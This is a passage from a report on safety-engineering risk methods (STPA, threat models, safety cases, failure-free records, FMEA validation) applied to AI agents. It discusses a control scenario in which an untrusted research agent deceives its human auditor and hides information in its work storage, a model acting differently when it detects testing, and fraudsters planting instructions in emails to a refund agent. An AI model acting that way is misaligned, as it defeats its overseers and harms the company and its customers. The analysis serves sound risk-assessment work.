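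Mylius applied the method to a more serious case, an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and has access to its confidential code. The developers do not know whether they can trust the agent, so other programs and a human auditor check its work. Other researchers had already sketched an argument that such an arrangement could be safe. Mylius listed six possible losses, concentrated on the theft of intellectual property, and followed four unsafe control actions back to their causes:

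- The security team notices an attempted leak but delays the shutdown, because the company is in a hurry to finish its research and the team lacks the authority to insist.
- A command to clear the agent's memory has no effect because of a software bug, and nobody checks whether it worked.
- The agent persuades the human auditor that suspicious work is harmless.
- The agent uses storage that it needs for its work to keep information it should have lost.

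Only the memory bug is a component failure in the ordinary sense. The delayed shutdown is an organizational problem that testing the model would never reveal.

Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that an unstructured discussion might miss. The exercise only partly supports this. It is a demonstration on paper for an imagined company, and Mylius compares the results with an earlier sketch that was never meant to be exhaustive. No second team analyzed the same system by another method, and Mylius accepts that other systematic approaches might have found the same causes. There is also some evidence from practice. At Google, two engineers applied STPA to the reliability of a service and found defects. They worked part-time for five months, which suggests that the method does not need much staff time. Their report concluded, with hindsight, that an earlier analysis would probably have prevented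 at least four major incidents. STPA has been tested more thoroughly in aviation, as the section on the Boeing 737 MAX describes.

The analyst now knows that a weekend attack could succeed, but STPA produces no probabilities, so the analyst can't tell whether a daily cap is worth the trouble it causes honest customers.

### Threat models: an opponent who adapts

Unlike an accidental slowdown, a fraudster can choose to hit a payment system at the worst possible moment. A threat model therefore describes the attackers, their routes, how often they try, how likely they are to succeed at each step, and how much damage a successful attack does.

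Suppose the analyst expects five groups of fraudsters, each of which tries 200 wordings a year. She estimates that 80% of the emails get past the spam filter, that the agent obeys 0.7% of those (the rate in the testers' trial), and that half of the resulting payments reach an account the fraudster controls:

5 × 200 × 0.8 × 0.007 × 0.5 = 2.8 successes a year

If the fraudsters use each successful wording for only one €150 refund, the expected loss is 2.8 × €150, or €420 a year. If they reuse each wording for sixty refunds over a weekend, the expected loss rises to 2.8 × €9,000, or about €25,000 a year. A cap of €1,000 a day would limit each weekend's loss to €2,000 and the expected annual loss to €5,600. The analyst can now compare this reduction with the cost of the cap, which the other three techniques did not allow.

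The 0.7% is the success rate of the retailer's testers, and professional fraudsters may do better or worse. Tests of advanced AI models for dangerous uses have the same problem. Besides automated tests and red-teaming, developers run uplift trials, which compare people who have access to the model with people who don't. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that each method rests on its own assumptions about the attacker, and that results depend on who takes part and what resources they get. A trial with students, for example, is weak evidence of what a state's weapons program could do with the same model.

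### Putting numbers on AI misuse

Threat models are the main way to assess harms that have never happened. An analyst can use existing records of criminals to estimate what a new AI model would change, even if there is no record of criminals using it.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, did this for nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. The project was led by SaferAI, a research organization, and a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), gives the general method. One of the nine models covers gangs that break into small and medium-sized companies, steal and encrypt their data, and demand a ransom. Without AI, the estimate is:

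10 gangs × 200 attempts each × 6.4% chance of success × $0.8 million damage ≈ $102 million a year

To estimate the number of gangs, the researchers began with about 700 criminal groups of all sizes and reduced that number using a series of assumed shares, such as the proportion that attack companies of this size. They considered anything from 1 to 40 gangs plausible. For the number of attempts, three rough calculations gave 150, 350 and 400, and the researchers settled on 200. The 6.4% is the product of the estimated chances of success at nine steps where the attack can fail, each between 50% and 90%. Small errors in these chances compound. If each chance were 1.1 times as high, the result would be 2.4 times as high.

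The researchers then estimated the effect of AI using two benchmarks, Cybench, a set of 40 hacking-competition tasks, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software vulnerabilities. They ranked the tasks by difficulty and asked nine cybersecurity experts to imagine that the gangs had an AI able to solve every task up to a given point in the ranking. The experts estimated how many gangs there would be, how often they would attack, and how likely they would be to succeed at each step. They gave a best guess and a range for each answer, discussed their differences, and then revised their figures.

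Each expert made 50 estimates for the ransomware model alone. For the other eight models, the researchers had a language model play five experts with different backgrounds. A computer then drew random values from the estimated ranges and multiplied them. It repeated this many thousands of times to show how much the total could vary.

For gangs using the best AI of October 2025, the simulated experts' estimates put the annual damage from this one type of attack between $8.8 million and $1.75 billion (the 5th and 95th percentiles), a factor of about 200. Even this range understates the disagreement, because the human experts expected AI to increase the damage much more than the simulated ones did, in some cases over ten times more.

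AI increased the expected damage in seven of the nine models and reduced it in the other two, which covered espionage and ransomware against large companies. The researchers attribute these reductions partly to the language model, which gave narrower ranges than the original estimates and so lost some of the very high values. They advise against basing decisions on the exact figures.

A regulator could not use a 200-fold range to decide whether an AI model exceeds a limit of, say, $500 million a year. Comparisons within a risk model are somewhat safer, because an error in the number of gangs affects the estimates with and without AI alike. The risk models also assume that attackers can get round an AI's safeguards completely and that defenders do not improve their methods in response. Both assumptions raise the estimated damage.

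Benchmarks also go out of date. The best score on Cybench was 55% in October 2025, but by July 2026, when Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) examined it in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, models were solving about 93% of the tasks. Evaluators cannot use a benchmark that almost every new model passes to tell which of them is more dangerous. Anterola and colleagues therefore preferred a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. No model completed the attack before 2026. Of two models released in April 2026, GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in six of ten. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate, since two successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between 3% and 56%.

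Anterola and colleagues used a similar formula to work out how tightly a developer would have to restrict access to such a model. They started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. To keep the additional damage below $1 billion a year, safeguards would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what they would have if the model were public. The researchers chose most of the other inputs themselves for illustration, so the 1.5% figure is only a starting point for discussion. They gave no figure for biological weapons because they found the evidence too thin.

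The method works best for new versions of existing crimes, because it multiplies a baseline number of attackers by the effect of AI. If no amateur has ever attacked a uranium plant, the baseline is zero, and the result is zero whatever the effect of AI. To get any other result, the analyst has to make up a number of attackers. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this and say that entirely unforeseen kinds of attack would need a different approach.

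### Safety cases: from results to an argument

The retailer's analyst now has a table of failure modes, a fault tree, a list of unsafe commands and an estimate of fraud losses. Her manager wants to know whether to launch. She could answer with a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. British nuclear regulation formally introduced the idea in 1965, and industries from car making to healthcare have since adopted it.

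In the retailer's safety case, the main claim might be that the agent will lose the company less than €10,000 a year. Supporting claims divide this into parts, and each needs both evidence and a reason why the evidence is sufficient:

| Claim | Evidence | Why the evidence is sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mistakes cost less than €3,000 a year | The FMEA and a trial on 500 customers | The trial emails are a fair sample of the usual ones |
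| Large wrongful refunds are very rare | The fault tree | The employee now reads the original email, so the safeguards fail independently |
| Fraud costs less than €6,000 a year | The threat model and the daily cap | The cap holds whatever the agent does |

Laying out the argument this way makes it easier to challenge. For example, a colleague can accept the trial results and still object that the 500 customers all wrote in one language. Mylius suggests building the argument directly from an STPA, with a claim for each loss, hazard and unsafe command, so that when the system later changes, people can see which claims to recheck.

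AI developers and government researchers have taken up safety cases since 2024, but safety engineering specialists are unimpressed with the results. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) makes three main criticisms.

The proposed safety cases focus on the decision to release a finished model. In other industries, engineers begin the safety case when development starts and maintain it until they retire the system. The safety of an aircraft engine depends on decisions made throughout its design, not just on a final test. A full safety case for an AI model would also cover earlier choices, such as what data to leave out of training.

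Some of the proposals also leave out the argument that should connect evidence to conclusion. In one published template, test results directly support the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack. The retailer would make the same mistake if it concluded that fraud was unlikely because only 14 of 2,000 test emails had worked. It would also need a reason to think that fraudsters will write the same kind of emails as the testers.

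The third danger is what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document that merely confirms a decision the company has already made. Some AI researchers share this worry. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, has argued that developers should focus on collecting evidence instead of building a case. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development.

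They also argue that advocates justify AI safety cases by the success of safety cases in other industries, and that this justification fails if the AI versions leave out the methods behind that success. This is right, but AI safety cases without those methods could still prove useful on their own merits. The criticism of narrow scope is also somewhat harsh, since the documents were presented as sketches and templates. The gap between evidence and claim is a more serious problem, because templates are meant to be copied.

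### What a design analysis can miss

A hazard that is not on the list counts as zero in every calculation. The retailer's four analyses all concern refunds, so they omit the possibility that the agent, which can read the whole order database, sends one customer's address to another. Engineers in the nuclear and aerospace industries can specify most failure modes in advance, but Jackson and colleagues stress that this does not hold for general-purpose AI in open-ended use. They describe a framework by Wisakanto and colleagues in which assessors work through a fixed classification of a system's capabilities, knowledge, means of action and areas of impact, so that they rely less on familiar scenarios. This makes assessors less likely to miss a hazard, but they can still miss one that the classification does not cover.

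Some assumptions go untested even when a test would be easy. The fault tree assumed that the employee misses 1% of wrongful refunds. The retailer could test this by slipping 100 fake wrongful refunds into the employee's queue over a few weeks. If the employee approved 30 of them, both safeguards would fail together 30 times in 10,000 rather than once, even without a common cause.

Guesses about attackers are harder to check. Jackson and colleagues note that experts struggle to give informed estimates without data to start from, and that sources often disagree about the damage done by past attacks, which makes it difficult to test a model against history. Experts also differ in how well they judge their own uncertainty. In Murray and colleagues' study, some experts consistently gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from everyone else's, as one would expect (a correlation of 0.8),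 while others hardly did so at all (0.08). Analysts can improve such estimates as incidents accumulate, as a later section explains, but before launch there are no incidents to use.

Neural networks make design-based assessment harder. An engineer can see from a valve's drawing how it might stick, but a language model's diagram shows only layers of simple calculations. The model's behavior depends on billions of numbers set during training, and nobody can tell from them which emailed instructions it will follow. If the supplier replaces the model, the retailer's flowchart, fault tree and control structure stay the same, but many of the probabilities in them may be wrong.

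The analyst can obtain new probabilities only by testing the new model or watching it in use. Tests cover only the inputs someone thought to try, and a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested, a concern raised at the workshop behind Jackson and colleagues' paper. This is a good reason to prefer safeguards that do not depend on the model's behavior. The daily cap is a few lines of ordinary code in the payment system, which the analyst can read and check. The cap will limit the loss whether the agent has misread an order, obeyed a fraudster or done something nobody had listed.

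## How much does a record without failures prove?

None of the retailer's four design analyses considered that the refund agent might send one customer's address to another. Suppose the agent has handled 30,000 emails without doing so. The company has then gained evidence about a hazard nobody had listed, just through ordinary use. Software engineers have a simple way to work out how much such a record proves, and they have also found its limits.

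### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that the agent leaks an address when it handles an email. The chance that it handles one email safely is 1 − p, and the chance that it handles n emails safely is (1 − p)^n, provided the emails are independent of each other. To find a 95% upper limit for p, the analyst looks for the value at which a clean run would have a chance of only 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

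Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, 30,000 emails without a failure put the upper limit on the failure rate at 3 in 30,000, or 1 in 10,000. If the true rate were higher, a run this long would have no failures less than one time in twenty. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, and the record is not enough to tell which.

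| Limit the retailer wants to support | Clean emails needed | Time at 10,000 emails a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 day |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3 months |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 25 years |

A record with one failure is still useful, but the limit rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n. For a system that runs continuously, n is the number of hours instead of the number of emails.

### One failure in a billion hours

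The best-known reliability target for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, one system would have to run without failure for three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, to support it. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even a system that met this target would leave a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years, and that each aircraft has many critical systems. Those figures imply about 100 million hours of flying, so even a failure-free record for the fleet's whole life would support only a limit of 3 failures in 100 million hours, which is 30 times worse than the target.

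In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long testers should expect to wait for the first failure of a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. The expected wait was 1.14 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They then looked for ways to shorten it.

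Testers can fix each fault they find and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, a program's chance of failure per input fell from 98% to under 0.1% over the first six bugs. If that trend continued, the program would reach the aviation target after 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. Frequent faults show up first, so the ones that remain are rare. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems where about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

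Another idea is to have three teams write the same program separately and let the three versions vote. If each version fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two of them will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions on a million inputs, joint failures were far more common than independence would predict. Some inputs are hard, so different programmers make mistakes on the same ones. Testing may not reveal these joint failures. In Butler and Finelli's example, each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure, and a tester who then assumed independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

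Speeding up the tests looks more promising. The rule is based on the number of uses, so a system that receives one input a month but can be tested on each in a tenth of a second could reach the aviation target in 16 days. Butler and Finelli set this aside because flight controls process ten inputs a second or more. The refund agent is closer to the slow case, since a tester can run months of stored emails through it quickly, but someone still has to check whether each answer was right. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, similarly argue that two decades of cheaper computing have made simulated testing much easier, and that the main doubt is now whether the test set-up itself can be trusted.

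### An even chance of another clean period

A passenger cares more about whether the next flight will be safe than about an upper limit on the failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini calculated the probability that a system will run for a further period without failure, given that it has already run for some time without one. This probability depends on what the observer believed beforehand, so they began with an observer who knows almost nothing and considers every failure rate equally plausible.

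After t clean hours, this observer gives each rate λ a weight in proportion to e^(−λt), the chance of a clean run at that rate. High rates lose most of their weight. Averaging over all the rates, the chance of a further s clean hours is

t / (t + s)

When s equals t, the chance is one half. After 1,000 clean hours, the observer should put the chance of no failure at 91% for the next 100 hours, 50% for the next 1,000, and 9% for the next 10,000. The same calculation gives a 5% chance that the failure rate exceeds 3/t, which agrees with the rule of three.

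Few observers know this little, and prior knowledge can justify more confidence, but then most of the confidence comes from that knowledge and not from the record. Suppose engineers test a system for 1,000 hours without a failure and want to conclude that it has an even chance of running for a million hours without one. Littlewood and Strigini give an example of a prior belief that would allow this conclusion. Engineers who held it would have put the chance of a million failure-free hours at 46% before the test, so the test adds only four percentage points.

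The engineers might base such a belief on their own track record. If their method has met its target in all of n earlier projects, and they knew nothing beforehand about how reliable it was, the chance that it will do so again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight successes, there is still a 10% chance that the new system will miss the target. This calculation also assumes that the new project resembles the earlier ones, and software engineering has no accepted way to measure resemblance.

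Highly reliable software may exist, but on this argument nobody can know in advance that they have it. Littlewood and Strigini later stressed that they had never proposed a fixed numerical limit, because what can be shown depends on the system, the evidence and the confidence required. Regulators have responded in different ways. The aviation guidance of the time set no numerical target for software errors and relied on good engineering practice, which the two researchers considered insufficient. British nuclear guidance assumed that safety-critical software would fail at least once in 10,000 demands, however good it looked, so other safeguards had to provide any further reduction in risk. The British approach seems sounder, since running 30,000 test demands without a failure is often feasible.

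### The assumptions behind the rule

The rule of three holds if the whole record comes from the same system under the same conditions, the uses are independent, and someone notices every failure. The retailer's fraud record shows how much independence matters. The company saw no fraud in its first 80,000 emails, which took eight months. If each email is a separate trial, the limit is 3 fraudulent refunds per 80,000 emails, or 4.5 a year, costing €675 at €150 each. But fraudulent emails come in batches. If the analyst instead counts attacks over time, the limit is three in eight months, or 4.5 a year, costing €40,500 at €9,000 each. The weekend attack in the ninth month would be almost impossible if the first calculation were right, but it is unsurprising under the second.

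Unnoticed failures weaken the limit. A customer whose address went to a stranger may never find out. If the retailer learns of only one leak in ten, the limit is ten times higher, so 30,000 emails without a known leak support a limit of 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 10,000.

### Ariane 5: the same software on a different flight

On June 4, 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and exploded about 40 seconds into its flight. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, 1996) traces the loss to software that had worked well on Ariane 4.

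The software belonged to the unit that measures the rocket's orientation and movement. One part of it aligned the unit before launch and served no purpose after lift-off. On Ariane 4, that part kept running for about the first 40 seconds of flight so that a late hold in the countdown would not force the crew to restart the alignment. Ariane 5 did not need this feature, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they thought it unwise to change software that worked.

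Ariane 5 builds up horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4. About 37 seconds after the ignition sequence began, a number related to that speed became too large for the 16 bits reserved for it, and the unit shut down, as its specification required after any such error. The backup unit ran identical software and had shut down a fraction of a second earlier for the same reason.

The first Ariane 5 flight failed because a value related to horizontal velocity grew too large for software reused from Ariane 4. The value could not get that large on an Ariane 4 flight, so a thousand more Ariane 4 flights without a failure would not have revealed the fault. Ariane 5 had not flown before, so its n in the rule of three was zero.

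Design-based assessment also missed the fault, although it came close to finding it. Engineers had searched the code for numbers that might overflow and found seven. They protected only four, partly to save computing time, and left the other three because they believed that the values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The board found no evidence that they had checked this belief against any flight path. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit on it. A ground test with simulated flight data would have exposed the fault.

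### Therac-25: a record that depended on the hardware

Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and government files. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had adapted the software from an older machine, the Therac-6, and reused routines from another, the Therac-20.

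Two patients in Tyler, Texas, died because of a fault in how the Therac-25's software handled corrections. If an operator typed "x" for X-rays, then quickly changed it to "e" for electrons, part of the machine could stay set for X-rays, which need a beam current about 100 times as strong. The Therac-20 had the same fault, but it had separate protective circuits that kept the beam off. AECL did not carry all of these hardware protections over to the Therac-25.

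Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, had noticed that his Therac-20 blew fuses as often as three times a week whenever a new class of students began using it. After the Tyler accidents, he found that the students' odd ways of correcting entries were triggering the fault. Each blown fuse was a near miss that nobody had recognized. The Therac-20's lack of overdoses was evidence about the software and the circuits together, but AECL reused only the software. Leveson and Turner describe safety as a quality of the system in which software is used. Hardware protection can also stop being independent of the software. Thirty years after the accidents, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

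The cancer center in Tyler treated more than 500 patients with the Therac-25 over two years before its first overdose, which supports an upper limit of 3 in 500 on the failure rate. The software worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone, according to *The Therac-25 Incidents*, a university course page based on Leveson's work. Thirty thousand treatments without an overdose would support a limit of 1 in 10,000. At that rate, a machine that gives 30 treatments a day, 250 days a year, would overdose a patient every 16 months on average.

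The record also understated the machine's failures. When a physicist in Georgia asked whether the machine could have burned the first victim, AECL's engineers said it could not. After the second overdose, in Ontario, the company could not reproduce the fault. It suspected a switch, modified it, and announced that safety had improved by a factor of at least 100,000. A hospital in Yakima, Washington, reported another injury a few months later, and Leveson and Turner quote AECL's reply that there had apparently been no similar cases. The hospital staff accepted this, partly because of the claimed improvement. Regulators could not correct the record, because the US Food and Drug Administration learned of less than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals. If only 1% of overdoses were reported, even 30,000 treatments without a reported overdose would support an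 upper limit no lower than 1 overdose in 100 treatments.

AECL made a fault tree in 1983, before any of the accidents. It left out software errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them, and it assigned, without justification, a probability of one in 100 billion to the computer selecting the wrong energy. The company's quality manager later described the testing as 2,700 hours of use. If those hours passed without failures, they support an upper limit on the failure rate of about one in 900 hours. That record was far too short to justify leaving out software errors, which later killed patients.

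An analysis of the Therac-25 after the accidents included software and gave it a failure rate of one in 10,000 hours, based on its "historical performance". *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, a sidebar to Leveson and Turner's study, objects that using a single rate for every software error is like using a single rate for every possible fault in a car. But the post-accident analysis also led AECL to add hardware locks for the two functions whose code its consultant could not vouch for, and those locks protect patients whether or not the rate is right.

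### Driverless cars: a long record with few deaths

Driverless cars' exposure can be measured precisely, in miles driven. In 2016, researchers at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calculated how far the cars would have to drive without a death to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers. The US rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the rule of three gives 275 million miles. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would have needed more than twelve years to drive that far.

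Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has now almost covered that distance. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, reports 271 million driverless miles, with 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. This is an 82% reduction, according to the company's statement in Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). For crashes causing serious injuries or worse, EVwire reports a 94% reduction, or 45 fewer crashes, over 220 million miles to March 2026. In its own comparison, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, as reported in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

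These figures imply the following approximate counts:

| Comparison | Miles | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury (Waymo) | 271 million | 185 | 1,026 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Serious injury or death (Waymo) | 220 million | 3 | 48 | 94% | 82–99% |
| Crashes (IIHS) | 50 million | 64 | 203 | 68% | 60–76% |

The intervals account only for chance variation in the number of Waymo crashes and treat the human rate as exact. On that basis, all three reductions are far too large to be due to chance. The interval for serious crashes is wide because it is based on about three events, and the true rate could be nearly three times the observed one.

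The human crash rate is a larger source of doubt. By Waymo's own figures, human drivers have 0.94 airbag-deployment crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 2.00 in Austin, so the expected number of crashes depends on where the cars drive. An overall result can also hide a weaker one in a particular place. The IIHS result did not hold in the same way in Austin, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026). Crash data for driverless cars are also much harder to sort through than data for human drivers, according to Hughes's *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* (2026). Still, Waymo and an outside body have both found large reductions, which is much stronger evidence than exists for most AI systems.

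Waymo's record is not yet strong evidence about deaths. Its most severe category combines deaths with serious injuries. At the 2016 rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would only just show that the cars are no worse. With one death, it would take about 435 million miles to show this. To show that the cars are ten times safer, Waymo would need 2.75 billion miles without a death, or 13 years of driving at 4 million miles a week. The right benchmark may also differ from the national average, which includes rural highways where few robotaxis go.

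The fall in serious crashes makes it likely that deaths have fallen too. This assumes that a serious Waymo crash is about as likely to kill someone as a serious crash by a human driver, and three crashes are too few to check that assumption.

### Updated models and adaptive attackers

An AI company can replace a model overnight. If the refund agent had leaked no address all year, its 120,000 emails would support a limit of 1 leak in 40,000 emails. But the supplier changed the model after ten months, and the 20,000 emails the new model has handled support a limit of only 1 in about 6,700. If the supplier changed the model every month, no version would handle more than 10,000 emails, and the retailer could never support a limit below about 1 in 3,300, however many years it ran the agent.

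Discarding the older emails guards against the possibility that the new model is much worse than the old one. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount, and that the only apparent way to rule this out is to run the new version for a long time. After the Ontario overdose, AECL made a fix that it claimed improved safety by five orders of magnitude, but the next patient suffered burns within months. Still, the new model probably resembles the old one, and a later section explains how to give earlier versions partial weight.

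Heavy use can rebuild a record quickly. If a chatbot holds 100 million conversations a day, one day without a reported failure after an update could support a limit of 3 failures per 100 million conversations, provided that someone would have noticed every failure. If people noticed only 0.05% of failures, as in the earlier example of the AI scribe, the limit would be 6 per 100,000. The record also wouldn't cover events that didn't happen that day, such as an election or a tax deadline.

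Attackers cause a different problem because they choose the inputs. Ordinary customers do not hide instructions in their emails, so the retailer's 80,000 emails without fraud hardly tested the agent's resistance to such instructions. The lack of fraud mainly showed that few people had tried it. Deliberate tests are better evidence, but even if the agent had resisted all 2,000 of the testers' hostile emails, the upper limit on its failure rate would still be 0.15%. A fraudster who sent 2,000 new wordings could then expect up to three successes, and one would be enough for another weekend attack. Fraudsters can also practice on another company's agent that uses the same model, so the first hostile email the retailer receives may be one that already works.

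## How many later incidents does a design analysis foresee?

The Ariane 5 engineers left three numbers unprotected, and AECL left software errors out of its fault tree. Those two cases became famous because they ended so badly, so they don't show how often design analyses miss something. Hospitals have better evidence, because some have both an FMEA of a process and staff reports of events in it. In three studies that compared the two, the FMEA teams had listed about three in five of the reported events. The hospitals call all these events incidents, although most were near misses or did little or no harm.

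### Two antibiotics

In 2009, two teams in an English hospital trust each carried out an FMEA on the use of vancomycin and gentamicin, from prescribing the antibiotics to monitoring the patient. Shebl and colleagues then searched the trust's database for reports from January 2006 to January 2009. They found 52, and 22 met their criteria. The others mostly fell outside the scope of the FMEA, such as reports on children. In 13 of the 22 reports (59%), the failure was of a type the teams had listed.

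Of the nine incidents the teams missed, seven were omitted doses and two were prescriptions for the wrong route into the body. The teams understood the process, since a researcher who followed staff at work identified the same main steps. Presumably they asked what could go wrong when a nurse gave the drug but didn't ask what would happen if nobody gave it. Adding "dose not given" to the table would have raised the matches from 13 to 20 out of 22, or 91%.

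The scores agreed with the reports even less. The teams expected most failures to happen at least once a month, while the staff who reported similar events mostly expected a repeat about once a year. The teams also gave most failures a severity of 5 to 7 out of 10, but every report described minor harm or none. Shebl and colleagues suggest that the teams imagined the worst outcome, whereas the person filing a report knew how the event had ended. If so, both ratings could be right. When a pharmacist catches an overdose in time, the person reporting it would record no harm, while an FMEA team would score the harm it could have caused.

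### Lung radiotherapy

Gilmore and Rowbottom (2021), in *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, made the same comparison at a UK cancer center. Seven doctors, physicists and radiographers spent just under 30 hours of staff time agreeing on 36 failure modes in radiotherapy for lung cancer. The center treated 750 lung cancer patients in two years, and staff filed 38 relevant reports. Thirty-four concerned near misses or departures from procedure, and the other four concerned minor radiation incidents. The list of failure modes covered 25 of the 38 reports (66%).

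The other 13 were six delays, three problems with appointments, two failures to take a weekly image, one failure to tell a patient that the aim of treatment had changed, and a software fault that the manufacturer considered unpredictable. As with the antibiotics, the team had focused on actions done wrongly and neglected omissions. Gilmore and Rowbottom suspect that scoring contributed, because a team that must score severity may overlook a long wait or an uninformed patient. They propose asking what ensures that each step happens. STPA already includes a similar question, but neither study tested whether an STPA team would have caught the omissions.

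The team later added four failure modes it had missed. By the center's own scoring, most were minor. One had an RPN of 64 and the others 12 or less, compared with 400 for the highest on the original list.

Yang, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Validating FMEA output against incident learning data*, found much the same for the planning of stereotactic body radiotherapy, a precise form of radiation treatment. In their FMEA, they listed 63 failure modes and anticipated 20 of 33 reported near misses (61%). They described this as missing 17%, because they divided the 13 missed events by the 76 failure modes that the two methods found in total. The share of reports missed, 39%, is more informative, because the 17% figure falls whenever a team adds failure modes that nobody has reported. Another 200 of them would have lowered it to 5%, even though the team would still have anticipated only 20 of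 the near misses.

Yang and colleagues also found that the missed events were, on average, less severe than the failures on the list. However, *Validating FMEA Against Incident Learning Data* (2014), a conference abstract on the same exercise, notes that three of the 13 missed events were rated severe or critical in the hospital's reporting system.

| Process | Reports | Foreseen | Share | 95% interval |
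|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two antibiotics | 22 | 13 | 59% | 36–79% |
| Stereotactic radiotherapy planning | 33 | 20 | 61% | 42–77% |
| Lung radiotherapy | 38 | 25 | 66% | 49–80% |

The intervals allow only for chance and assume that each report is independent. The real uncertainty is larger, because seven omitted doses in one hospital trust, for example, are hardly seven independent tests of a team's foresight.

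### Two workshops on one clinic

If a design analysis found nearly all the risks in a process, two analyses of the same process would produce nearly the same list. Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, at a London service whose pharmacists manage patients on warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Two groups of five, matched by profession, worked from the same diagram of the service with the same facilitators. One group spent six hours on a version of FMEA designed for healthcare. The other spent two hours on the structured what-if technique (SWIFT), in which a facilitator asks questions such as "What would happen if the patient list did not arrive?"

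The FMEA group found 72 risks and the SWIFT group found 61. Only 16 of the FMEA group's risks had a full match on the SWIFT group's list, and 14 had a partial match. None of the 12 risks that the FMEA group considered most serious had a full match. The SWIFT group's shorter session partly explains what it missed, but the FMEA group had three times as long and still missed 33 of the SWIFT group's 61 risks.

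Potts and colleagues estimated the total number of risks from the overlap between the two groups' findings, using a method that zoologists use to count animals. If partial matches count as half, the SWIFT group found 32% of the FMEA group's risks. If the 61 risks it found were also 32% of all the risks in the service, the total is 61 / 0.32, or about 190. The two groups together found about 110, which leaves about 80 that neither noticed. The calculation assumes that every risk is equally easy to think of. Some are harder than others, just as some inputs caused several of the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment to fail at once, and this makes the true total higher than the estimate. If the researchers were too strict about what counts as a match, the true total is lower.

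Earlier analyses of critical events at the service, along with interviews, had identified communication with family doctors and other health services as a main danger, but both workshops largely missed it. Their diagram covered only work under the service's own control, so the subject would not naturally come up at any step. The retailer's analyst made a similar mistake when she examined only refunds and overlooked the customers' addresses.

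### Why these are not failure rates

The studies compare an FMEA's list of risks with incident reports, which are a small and uneven sample of what happens, so they don't show that an FMEA misses two risks in five. Shebl and colleagues cite one study in which reporting systems caught about 6% of the harmful events found by a systematic review of patient records, and another in which such systems caught 1% of prescribing errors.

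Suppose a hospital has 1,000 failures in a year, and its FMEA team foresaw the type of 900 of them. The share of reports that the team foresaw depends on which failures staff report:

| | Foreseen types reported | Other types reported | Share of reports foreseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff report 1% of foreseen types and 10% of others | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| Staff report 10% of foreseen types and 1% of others | 90 | 1 | 99% |

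The case in the first row could easily occur in practice, because an omitted dose can leave a visible gap on a drug chart, while a slightly wrong dose may look like any other entry.

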